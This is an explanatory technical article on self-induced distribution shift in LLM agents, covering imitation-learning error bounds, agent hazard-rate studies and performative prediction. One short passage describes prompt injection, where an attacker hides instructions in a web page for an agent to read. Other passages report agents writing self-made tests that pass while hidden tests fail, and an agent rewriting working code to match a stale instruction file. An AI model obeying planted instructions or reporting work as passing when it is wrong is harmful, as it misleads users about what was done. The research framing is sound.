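# Self-induced distribution shift: how an agent's earlier actions change the inputs to its later decisions

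## What it means for an agent to shift its own inputs

Self-induced distribution shift is a change in a machine-learning system's inputs caused by the system's own earlier behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied it in recommendation systems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). The articles a news feed shows affect who keeps reading and what those readers come to like, so the feed later predicts the clicks of an audience it helped to shape. An AI agent on a long task does something similar within minutes. It edits files, runs commands and takes notes, and later reads the results as information about the task.

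### The agent loop

An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the program around the model, combines standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request into a text called the context. The model reads the context and produces either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a shell command that prints a file. If the model produces a tool request, the harness runs the command, adds the request and its output to the context, and calls the model again. A single user request can set off hundreds of these rounds. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from its start to success, failure or time-out. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) borrow this term from reinforcement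 learning.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the step as a formula, which in plain type reads:

C(t+1) = C(t) + (a(t), o(t))

C(t) is the context at step t, a(t) is the action, o(t) is the resulting observation, and the plus sign means appending. According to Gumaan, almost every agent framework applies this literally, copying the action into the context word for word whether or not it worked.

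The model's weights stay fixed during an episode, so the probability of each next action depends on C(t). An action at step 5 can influence the choice at step 50 only through something in C(50). In Codex, the record of the earlier action is usually still there, because the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Bolin explains that keeping the prefix unchanged lets the server reuse earlier computation.

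The formula has one regular exception. When the context nears the model's limit, the harness compacts it, replacing the record with something shorter. An early version of Codex prompted the model for a summary and used that summary as the new input. The agent's output still affects its later inputs, since the agent now works from its own account of what it did.

### The distribution an agent induces

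Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. Krueger and colleagues describe the two common kinds. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes. In concept shift, the relation between inputs and right answers, P(y|x), changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer.

Most statistical learning theory assumes that examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so a model's answer to one example has no effect on which example comes next. An agent violates this assumption at every step, because its actions affect what it sees next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) studies programs that learn to steer a car in a video game by imitating a human player, but its notation also fits language-model agents.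 Let π be the policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, and let d_π(t) be the distribution of situations at step t when π has chosen all the earlier actions. The induced distribution is the average of these distributions over an episode of T steps, d_π = (1/T) Σ d_π(t).

A learner trained on an expert's demonstrations learns to act well in the situations the expert meets. When it acts on its own, one mistake may lead it into situations unlike any in the demonstrations. Ross and colleagues bound how badly its errors can then compound.

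A language-model agent's "situation" includes the whole history, with the agent's own reasoning and tool calls, as well as the state of some files. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and measures how two student models drifted from an expert. The students, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had learned to fix software bugs from recorded runs of the expert, a stronger model called Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers ran students and expert 50 times each on 10 problems, turned the history at every turn into a vector, and measured the distance between the distributions of student and expert vectors. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept growing after that. Random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed close together throughout.

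This shows that the students' histories become less and less like the expert's, but not that the difference causes their failures. A model trained on its own runs with reinforcement learning has presumably encountered many more of the situations it creates.

### Three channels: transcript, workspace and store

The transcript, a running record of the agent's actions and their results, automatically becomes part of its next input. It includes failed commands, partly correct theories and statements such as "the bug is now fixed." Models tend to make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors, an effect known as self-conditioning. Statements that were true when recorded can also mislead, because a test result stays in the transcript after a later edit has made it obsolete.

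The workspace W(t) consists of the files, databases and running programs that the agent can change. Running the action a(t) in W(t) produces the observation o(t) and a changed workspace W(t+1). An edit can therefore drop out of the context and return much later as a search result, with nothing to mark it as the agent's own work. Clearing the transcript doesn't remove the edit. Undoing it requires making another edit or restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of an earlier state.

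Search tools can introduce further errors after an agent edits code. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (Shi, 2026) examines tools that answer a query by combining current source code with an index of which function calls which. If an agent renames a function and queries such a tool right away, the index may be temporarily out of date. The combined answer then describes a program that never existed, and the agent may try to repair a broken call that isn't there. In 30 trials of a rename, two released tools each gave at least one such answer every time, while Shi's own tool gave none.

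The store holds notes or memories that the agent writes and later retrieves. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes it with two functions. The first reads from the memory M(t) to help choose the action a(t). The second uses M(t), the action and its outcome to produce M(t+1), and it can add, summarise, merge or delete entries. A bad entry can therefore affect many later steps, and other episodes if the store is kept after the task ends.

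*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an example among agents that learn in a block-building world by keeping notes. One agent had wrongly recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It was among the worst tower builders in its group. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, its towers got significantly taller. This is only one agent, but the researchers changed little besides the note, so the result is better evidence than a correlation would be.

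### A helper that returns milliseconds

In an invented example, a coding agent has to add retries to a program that fetches web pages. The project measures time in seconds, and its configuration contains the line `timeout = 30`. At step 12 the agent writes a helper function, `elapsed(start)`, which returns the time since `start` in milliseconds. The harness reports that it saved the file, and no error appears.

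At step 40 the agent needs to make the program stop retrying once the timeout has passed. It searches the project for an existing way to measure time, finds `elapsed`, assumes from it that the project uses milliseconds, and writes code that gives up when `elapsed(start) > timeout`. The project's configuration sets the timeout to 30, so the program gives up after 30 milliseconds. The agent then writes a test that sets the timeout to 2000, simulates two seconds of waiting and checks that the retries stop. The test passes. If the agent keeps notes, it may add that durations in this project are in milliseconds.

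Nothing the agent read at step 40 looked strange. Many good projects contain a helper that returns milliseconds, and in code that other people wrote, an existing helper is decent evidence of the local convention. Here it was evidence only of what the agent had done at step 12. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, this is closer to concept shift than to covariate shift, because the text is familiar but what it implies about the right answer has changed. A measure of how unusual the context looks, like the vector distances above, could miss this shift entirely.

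The worst part is that the test passes. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) warns that unit tests confirm what a program does without proving that wrong code would fail, and that this matters most when one agent writes both the code and the tests. It recommends breaking the code on purpose to see whether a test fails. That is good practice, but it wouldn't help here, because the agent's test checks for the wrong thing. If `elapsed` were changed to return seconds, the test would fail, as a sensitive test should.

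Agents do write such tests. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build 73 software features in stages, each agent extending its own code in one continuous session, and scored every stage with hidden tests. In 239 stages that started from sound code, the agent's checks covered every requirement and its last test run passed, yet the hidden tests for the new behaviour failed. *FeatureArc* examines 60 of these cases closely. The expectation the agent missed was written in a specification in 34 cases, followed from the specifications in 12, and followed from the existing code in 14. A convention like seconds would be found in the existing code.

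The copied helper also has a real counterpart. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of three maintenance tasks and ran each later task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agent's own. In one sequence, the agent first had to write a function, `from_string`, that reads a patch from text. It split the text into lines in a way that dropped the line endings, and hidden tests failed. The next task was to make a related part of the program accept text directly. The agent solved this task when it started from the developers' version. When it started from its own, it read its faulty line-splitting code, reused it and failed. The mistake came back through the workspace as it did with the copied helper, although these were successive tasks rather than steps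 of one episode.

### Four problems that look similar

An agent's inputs can also shift for reasons the agent didn't cause. Krueger and colleagues mention a crash predictor trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a grid world in which obstacles that stood still during training start to move. For coding agents, the cause is often an outdated document. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents an instruction file that contradicted the project's code, and in 20 of 80 runs Codex rewrote working code to match the file. In 17 of those 20, the project's original tests then failed. The misleading file came from outside, but anything the agent did after the rewrite started from its own edits, so an external shift can lead to a self-induced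 one within the same run.

An attacker can also plant text for an agent to read, such as an instruction hidden in a web page. This is called prompt injection, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to language models not reliably separating trusted instructions from untrusted text. Self-induced shift doesn't require an attacker. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves a wrong note, relies on it and writes it down again, without anyone outside supplying the error. Defences that quarantine text from outside sources are unlikely to catch this, because they treat the agent's own notes as trusted.

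Model collapse is a different case, in which quality can degrade over generations as developers train each new model on text from its predecessor. That damage is in the weights, whereas within an episode the weights stay fixed and only the context changes. Chen and colleagues add that training averages over a whole corpus, while an agent retrieves a few records at a time, so which records it happens to draw matters much more.

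Length is the hardest of the four to isolate, because a transcript that accumulates mistakes also gets longer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that long inputs hurt performance even when the model could retrieve everything relevant and all distractions had been removed. In a lookup task, however, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) found that 32,000 tokens of neutral text did not hurt a small model's performance. At equal length, the loss depended on whether the surrounding text competed with the evidence for the model's attention. The tasks differ enough that both results may hold.

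Evidence from agents suggests that context length isn't the main cause of their decline. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared ordinary runs with runs on a compressed context and runs on a padded one. Padding left the rate of decline about the same and compression made it steeper, so the paper attributes the decline to the number of dependent steps. This doesn't yet prove self-induced shift, because a longer chain has more places to fail even when every input is sound.

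Wang and colleagues found that agents passed the hidden tests for a stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time when the previous stage had succeeded and 22.6% when it had failed, a gap of almost 48 points. Pass rates differed by only 5 or 6 points between stages with and without a compacted context. Some of the larger gap must come from hard features and weak agents, which would lead to repeated failures anyway. Comparing agents on the same stage of the same feature controls for the feature's difficulty, and the pass rates are still 72.6% after a success and 29.0% after a failure.

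### Changing the workspace is the job

A coding agent has to change its workspace to be useful. Bolin remarks that a software agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits, rather than its closing message to the user. Krueger and colleagues use a collision alarm to make the general point that a system's effect on its own inputs can be desirable. If the alarm works, drivers brake and crashes become rarer, which shifts the alarm's data as intended.

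So the problem comes from misleading inputs, and the paired runs of Pan and colleagues support this directly. Across 1,996 comparisons, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when building on their own earlier changes than when building on the developers'. The loss was concentrated in cases where the inherited code already failed tests from earlier tasks. When the code passed all those tests and the next task wasn't already done, agents did as well on their own code as on the developers'. The estimated difference was 2.7 points in favour of their own code (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1).

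The agents' own code sometimes helped. Among these sound starting points, agents were more likely to solve a task they had failed on the developers' code if their earlier change had already touched the functions the task required. On tasks they solved from both starting points, they also tended to use fewer tokens when there was such overlap. This part of the analysis is exploratory and rests on 53 such successes, but it fits the invented case. If `elapsed` had returned seconds, the same search would have found it, and copying its convention would have been correct.

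## How errors compound over a long episode

### Independent errors

The simplest model of a long task gives every step the same chance p of coming out right, whatever happened before. If a single wrong step ruins the task, an agent gets through t steps with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to work out the longest task an agent can complete with a chosen probability s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives:

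H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, an agent with p = 0.99 manages about 69 steps, and one with p = 0.999 about 693. The gain of 0.9 percentage points would hardly show on a test of single steps, yet it makes the feasible task ten times longer. But a user who wants the task to succeed 99% of the time can give the agent with p = 0.99 only one step.

The formula assumes that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the agent never corrects itself. Without correction, the first error fails the task regardless of how it changes later inputs. Those changes can affect the result only if the agent could still have recovered, or if the score counts how many steps went wrong. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for this calculation. In their experiments, models got steps wrong more often as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of constant accuracy.

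### The quadratic bound

Imitation learning theory deals with scores that count wrong steps. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost when policy π runs for T steps. The expert's policy is π*, and ε is the probability that π picks a different action from the expert in the situations the expert encounters. Ross and colleagues restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved in 2010:

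J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the probability of leaving the expert's path, and the other from the number of mistakes that can follow. Until its first mistake, the learner encounters only situations that the expert also reaches, where it errs at rate ε, so the probability that it leaves the expert's path within T steps is at most Tε. After that, it may face situations the demonstrations never covered and get every remaining step wrong, making up to T mistakes.

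The bound uses the error rate on the expert's situations because a developer can measure it, since training and held-out examples both come from demonstrations. A model that scores 99% on these examples has ε = 0.01 in the expert's situations. Its error rate in other situations is unknown, and the bound is calculated for the worst case there.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) calculate this worst case directly in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and a learner that gets every step wrong from then on makes T − t + 1 errors. For ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the expected total is about 10.9 wrong steps, while the bound is 25. At T = 100 the bound is 100, which is every step, so at this error rate it places no limit on the errors of a coding agent that runs for hundreds of steps.

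Many agent benchmarks score a task only as passed or failed. A failed task counts as one failure however many steps went wrong, so imitation errors add at most Tε to the chance of failure, which grows with T rather than T². This is close to the independent-error model, in which the chance of failure is 1 − (1−ε)^T. The quadratic growth applies to damage that accumulates step by step, such as broken functions or wrong database entries.

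### Kääriäinen's example

A learner that is lost for good is an extreme case. Ross and colleagues also cite a milder example that Kääriäinen gave in 2006, in which a model predicts the next item of a sequence. In training the model reads the correct previous item and errs with probability ε. In use it reads its own previous output, and the expected number of mistakes over T items can reach:

T/2 − (1 − (1−2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

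With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, this is 25 − 16.08 + 0.5, or about 9.4 mistakes. If no mistake led to others, the expected number would be 50 × 0.01 = 0.5.

Suppose a model has learned to produce an alternating string of zeros and ones by writing the opposite of the previous item, but with probability ε = 0.01 it repeats the item instead. When it reads its own output, a single slip makes every later item wrong until another slip puts it back in step, even though the model applies its rule correctly in between. The chance that item t is wrong is (1 − (1−2ε)^t)/2, which is 1% for the first item and about 32% for the fiftieth.

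The model applies its rule as reliably at item 50 as at item 1, and only its input has become worse. The same was true of the hypothetical coding agent that copied its own millisecond helper.

Whether reported accuracy falls over a long run therefore depends heavily on what counts as an error. Sinha and colleagues define step accuracy as whether an update is right given the previous state, even if that state was wrong. By this definition, the model with the alternating string stays at 99% throughout, but its accuracy drops from 99% to 68% when its output is compared with the true sequence.

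### Recoverability

Nothing in the alternating string lets the model find out that it is out of step. Many tasks are more forgiving, and Ross and colleagues express how forgiving with a constant u. Take any situation the learner can reach, let it choose any action there, and let the expert do everything afterwards. The constant u is the most that this one action can add to the total cost. The bound then becomes:

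J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The proof replaces the learner with the expert one step at a time, starting from the last step. Each replacement matters only if the two would have chosen differently, which happens with probability ε on average, and then it reduces the total loss by at most u. Adding up the T replacements gives a bound of uTε.

For ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the extra cost is at most 0.5u. If an expert could recover from any mistake at a cost of two steps, u is 2, and the extra cost over the whole episode is at most one step's worth. If some mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, which raises the bound back to 25.

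Here ε has a new meaning: the error rate in the situations that the learner itself brings about, which can't be determined from demonstrations alone. The DAgger algorithm, from the same paper, trains on those situations to lower this rate. An agent that fails to repair a repairable mistake commits further errors, which raise ε. The agent's skill at recovering therefore affects ε, while u depends on how forgiving the task is.

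In a coding task, an expert can fix a typo that stops the program from starting with one edit. Deleting the only copy of a database may make the whole task fail. The helper that returns milliseconds falls between these and becomes harder to fix over time: one edit would be enough at step 13, but after step 40 the expert would also have to correct the retry code, the test and perhaps a note. Because u is a maximum, a single irreversible command determines its value for the whole task, even if the agent hardly ever runs that command. For an agent with unrestricted shell access, u is probably close to T, although the agent's typical mistake does far less damage.

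### Whether better learning removes the penalty

The quadratic bound takes ε as given. Later theorists asked how the total error falls with more demonstrations, and whether it must grow with episode length at all.

Rajaraman and colleagues studied problems with a finite set S of situations, each of which the learner must learn separately. With N demonstrations of length H, the learner's shortfall against the expert is of order |S|H²/N in the worst case. Episodes twice as long therefore need four times as many demonstrations to keep the same shortfall. No algorithm can improve on this worst case, even if it can question the expert while it acts. The hard cases contain situations the learner never saw in training, where it doesn't know what the expert would do or where each action leads. If the learner does know where actions lead and the expert is deterministic, the shortfall grows no faster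 than H^1.5.

A language-model agent doesn't fit this setting well. Almost every transcript is new, so a learner that treated each one separately would be guessing at nearly every step. Language models can still choose reasonable actions because they generalise from similar transcripts.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a much more favourable result for training with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the expert's action. Summed over an episode, this loss is the negative log probability of the whole demonstration, so training fits the distribution of complete runs. For a deterministic expert, the gap in reward between the expert and the model is of order R log|Π| / n, where R is the largest possible total reward, Π is the set of policies the model could represent, and n is the number of demonstrations.

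Episode length doesn't appear in this expression. On a pass-or-fail task, R is 1, so the gap doesn't grow with length. If every step has its own reward, R equals H and the gap grows linearly with length. Foster and colleagues also trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with episodes of various lengths. The gap did not grow with length in either, and it shrank slightly in the Atari game.

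The result requires that Π contain the expert's policy and that the model use the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, log|Π| would grow with H and growth would be quadratic again, so this result is consistent with that of Rajaraman and colleagues. When rewards come at every step, an expert that chooses its actions with some randomness also makes quadratic growth unavoidable in the worst case, though a condition similar to recoverability can make it linear again.

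Language-model agents that learn from demonstrations use the logarithmic loss and shared parameters, but it is much more doubtful that their model class contains the expert. Lauffer and colleagues, for instance, trained student models to imitate a much stronger model. Human experts also act on knowledge that never enters a transcript, such as something a colleague told them.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines the case where the model class doesn't contain the expert. It compares the trained model with the best model in the class, using the squared Hellinger distance, a bounded measure of how far two distributions over complete runs differ. Standard next-token training can produce about H times the error of the best model, where H is the number of steps in a run, until the error reaches its ceiling. More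 data doesn't remove this factor. Another method keeps the factor constant but is computationally impractical, and any objective that adds up a loss for each step can incur a factor of order H.

*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) concludes that the factor of H in the earlier result is an artefact of the Hellinger distance. The paper instead uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which training with the logarithmic loss minimises and which adds up exactly over the steps of a sequence. If the ratio between the true and the modelled probabilities stays bounded, the trained model comes within a constant factor of the best one at any length. A penalty linear in H remains, but it belongs to the error from limited data and shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

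*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that makes this conclusion less reassuring. A model uses a single parameter, between 0 and 1, for two kinds of input. Setting it to 0 handles the common kind perfectly. The rare kind, which occurs with probability 1/H, requires a string of H ones, and setting the parameter to 1 comes closest to producing it.

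With the parameter at 0, the model is wrong only on rare inputs, so its Hellinger error is of order 1/H. But the logarithmic loss on a rare input adds up over H items, which offsets the rarity, so training sets the parameter to 1. The model is then noticeably wrong on common inputs as well, and its Hellinger error no longer shrinks as H grows. Even the best setting has a large Kullback-Leibler error here, so the guarantee of Xu and colleagues that the model comes within a constant factor of that error still holds but is of little use.

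No item in this example depends on an earlier one, so the model's mistakes never change its inputs. Error that grows with length is therefore not enough to show self-induced shift, because a poor fit can also produce it, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

Jiang and colleagues also give a fast algorithm that reduces the factor H to √H for a simple family of models that generate zeros and ones. For a sequence of 10,000 items, the factor falls from 10,000 to 100. They prove that no fast algorithm can do better in general if it must return a model from the class, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. Language models are far from this family, and their developers don't use this algorithm. The earlier example is more relevant because developers do train language models by maximising likelihood. Many developers then add reinforcement learning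 on the model's own runs, which these theorems don't cover.

### Constant, falling or rising?

Data from real agents could show whether they become more likely to fail as an episode goes on. In survival analysis, the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far, is called the hazard. The formula p^t has a constant hazard. The hazard should rise if mistakes lead to more mistakes, and it could fall if an agent learns about its task as it works.

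Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failure at each step, explained the available data about as well as anything. The data came from METR, a research organisation that had run agents on 170 tasks and estimated how long each would take a human. Ord counted each minute of human working time as a step. With a constant hazard, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had an 80% success rate at 15 minutes and a 50% success rate at 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and that agents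 were bad at recovering from mistakes.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)^k), in which the hazard falls if k is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and was 0.37 for humans. This matters most to users who need high reliability. With a constant hazard, the 99% task length is about 1/70 of the 50% length, but with k = 0.6 it is roughly 1/1,200.

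It would be surprising if agents really became less likely to fail as they went on, and Ord had already mentioned another explanation in a 2025 footnote, that some tasks are harder per minute than others. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and half have one of 100 minutes, each with a constant hazard. Average success then drops by 28% between 0 and 10 minutes but by only 7% between 100 and 110 minutes, because almost all the successes at that length are on the easier tasks. The hazard calculated from average success therefore falls over time, even though each task's hazard is constant.

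Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. If difficulty varies between tasks in the same way at every length, a fitted Weibull shape parameter of 0.6 shows only that the parameter within a task is at least 0.6. A falling, constant or rising hazard could each produce the same curve, and more data of this kind could not distinguish them.

The largest study to report the opposite trend has a similar weakness. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks, totaling 23,392 episodes. With a standard harness, average success was 76.3% on tasks that take a human up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes, and 52.1% on longer ones. They conclude that reliability decays faster than a constant error rate would predict. One of their two worked examples is Qwen3 30B, which solved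 75.8% of the short tasks. They assume that long tasks take about four times as many steps, so a constant error rate would give 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model solved only 22.2%.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that long tasks take four times as many steps as short ones. If they took 5.4 times as many, a constant rate would predict exactly 22.2%, and even the shortest long task takes a human six times as long as the longest short one. Even with a factor of four, eight of the ten other models did better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts, so their results don't support the conclusion either. Human time is also a poor guide to the number of steps. Khanal and colleagues report that document tasks of 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of similar length need 15 to 25. Average success was also slightly higher on the very long tasks than on the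 long ones, so the two groups must differ in more than length.

Khanal and colleagues found that GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing even the first subtask in 1% of short episodes and 25% of very long ones. They take this as a sign that errors cluster, but a simpler reading is that long tasks are harder from the start, since an agent that fails this early has had little time to accumulate mistakes.

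That possibility also limits what repeated runs can show. If two runs of the same task usually succeed or fail together, tasks must differ a lot in difficulty. Zhao uses this agreement between runs to separate differences between tasks from changes within them. After this separation, the hazard appears to rise for all five leading models in the older of two releases of METR's data. In the newer release, it appears to rise for three of the five models for which the strictest comparison was possible. When Zhao kept only tasks that humans had been timed on, none of the ten leading models in the newer release clearly showed a rise. Interpreting any of these results as a change within a task also requires assuming that the beginning of a long task is as easy as a short task.

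Zhao tested this requirement on chains of simple arithmetic, where each value depends on the one before. The first 24 steps of a 48-step chain were identical to a 24-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on the short chain and in 573 of 800 on the long one. With gpt-oss-20b and chains twice as long, the success rates differed by 31.5 percentage points, so the requirement failed for both models.

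The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. The researcher supplied those lists, so this part of the effect isn't self-induced.

The hazard also rose within runs, at least on some chains. At a constant hazard, the chance of still being right at step 48 would be the square of the chance at step 24. In the first experiment, the actual chance at step 48 was on average about 50 percentage points lower than that. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for the rest as a new task, its failure rate fell back to roughly that of a short chain. We would expect this from self-induced shift, but the new task also had a shorter list, so the experiment can't show which caused the drop. The chains also involved no tools or files, and agents might behave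 differently.

Records of individual steps show more directly how agents behave, and *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* also reports that accuracy falls within episodes. However, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most such evidence is observational, so task difficulty may explain part of the link between early and late errors. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by experimentally planting errors in a model's history.

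*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes a model of failure that allows for recovery. At each step, a sound run picks up an error with probability q, and a run that contains an error recovers with probability r or fails with probability b. If b and r are both 0.1, half of all errors end in failure. Raising r to 0.4 cuts this to one in five.

Even with all three probabilities fixed, the hazard in this model rises at first. A run that starts without errors has none that could turn into a failure, so its hazard starts at zero and rises until new errors and recoveries balance out. An agent's hazard can therefore rise early in an episode without the agent becoming more prone to mistakes. Self-conditioning would also raise q itself.

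## Performative prediction and how far it applies to one episode

Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning that began in 2020, studies models whose use changes the data that developers later retrain them on, and where this cycle leads. Unlike imitation learning theory, it doesn't judge the model against an expert. Its usual examples are banks, schools and websites, where each round of use and retraining may take months. An agent's decisions similarly change its later inputs within an episode, but nobody retrains the model during the episode, so only part of the theory applies.

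### Predictions that change their own outcome

A bank that estimates a high risk of default may charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. Some predictions defeat themselves instead. If a navigation service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

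The economist Oskar Morgenstern had already argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would cause activity that invalidated it, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose publishing a forecast f leads to an outcome R(f), with both between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal line where R(f) = f, and a forecast at that point will be correct after it is published.

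Perdomo and colleagues replace the single forecast with a model that has parameters θ. Their distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of data that results from using this model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. Averaging the loss over the model's own data gives its performative risk:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice because a new model changes both the predictions and the data. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data D(θ) that its own use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

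Stability is easier to check than optimality. A developer can collect data, retrain, and see whether the new model does better on those data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because data collected there never provide evidence against the model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that to check optimality, a developer would have to know how every other model would do on the data that model would produce.

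The error rate in Ross and colleagues' recoverability bound is how often the learner's action differs from the expert's in situations the learner itself brings about. If each difference counts as a loss of 1, this error rate is a performative risk.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of solution with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the coin comes up heads (Y = 1) with probability:

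P(Y = 1 | X) = 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X

The model forecasts this probability as 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared difference between Y and the forecast. μ is the coin's own bias, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the coin. In this example, μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25.

A developer starts with θ = 0, which forecasts 50% for every toss. When X is 1, the coin comes up heads 60% of the time, so the best fit is θ = 0.1. Using that model raises the bias to 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.125, so the developer retrains to θ = 0.125, and then to 0.131 in the next round. Each round closes three quarters of the remaining distance to μ/(1−ε), which is about 0.133. At that value, the model's forecast for X = 1 matches the actual frequency of heads, 63.3%.

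This calibrated model is stable but not optimal. The optimum is μ/(1−2ε) = 0.2, where the model forecasts a 70% chance of heads for X = 1 but heads come up 65% of the time. The expected loss is the variance of the coin plus the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability of heads. At the stable point, the difference is zero and the variance is 0.2322. At the optimum, the squared difference adds 0.0025, but the coin is more lopsided and its variance is 0.2275, so the total is 0.2300.

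Retraining misses this gain because it treats the data as fixed. The optimal model, θ = 0.2, produces data that θ = 0.15 fits best, so a developer who retrained would abandon the optimal model. That model's advantage comes from making the coin easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering.

### When retraining settles down

Retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues guarantee that it does under a condition on three quantities:

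- The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The shift is the average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn the old distribution into the new one.
- The smoothness β is the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the data. A small β means a gentle response.
- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss as the parameters vary. A large γ gives the loss a sharp minimum, which is hard to move.

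Retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if ε < γ/β. If two models' parameters are a distance of 1 apart, their data differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most βε. Retraining moves each model to the point where its slope is zero, and because the losses have curvature of at least γ, those points are at most βε/γ apart. If this ratio is below 1, the models get closer every round. For the coin the ratio is 0.25, so each round left a quarter of the distance.

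A weak response also keeps the stable model close to the optimal one, at most 2Lε/γ away, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data.

The condition fails when a small change in the model can make the data jump. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast θ is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 0 then leads to the outcome 1, retraining gives a forecast of 1, and that leads to the outcome 0. The forecasts alternate forever, and no stable model exists. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that such jumps are common. For example, schools may give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, which makes the actual chance of graduating jump at the cutoff.

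Farina and Perdomo get around the problem by letting the learner choose at random among several models. Regret is the extra loss that a sequence of T models incurs compared with the best single model on the same data, and a no-regret algorithm keeps it growing more slowly than T, whatever data arrive. Farina and Perdomo prove that a uniform mixture of the T models is stable up to a gap of Regret/T, with no assumption about the distribution map. This holds because no-regret guarantees already cover an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, and a population that reacts to the model is no harder to handle than that opponent.

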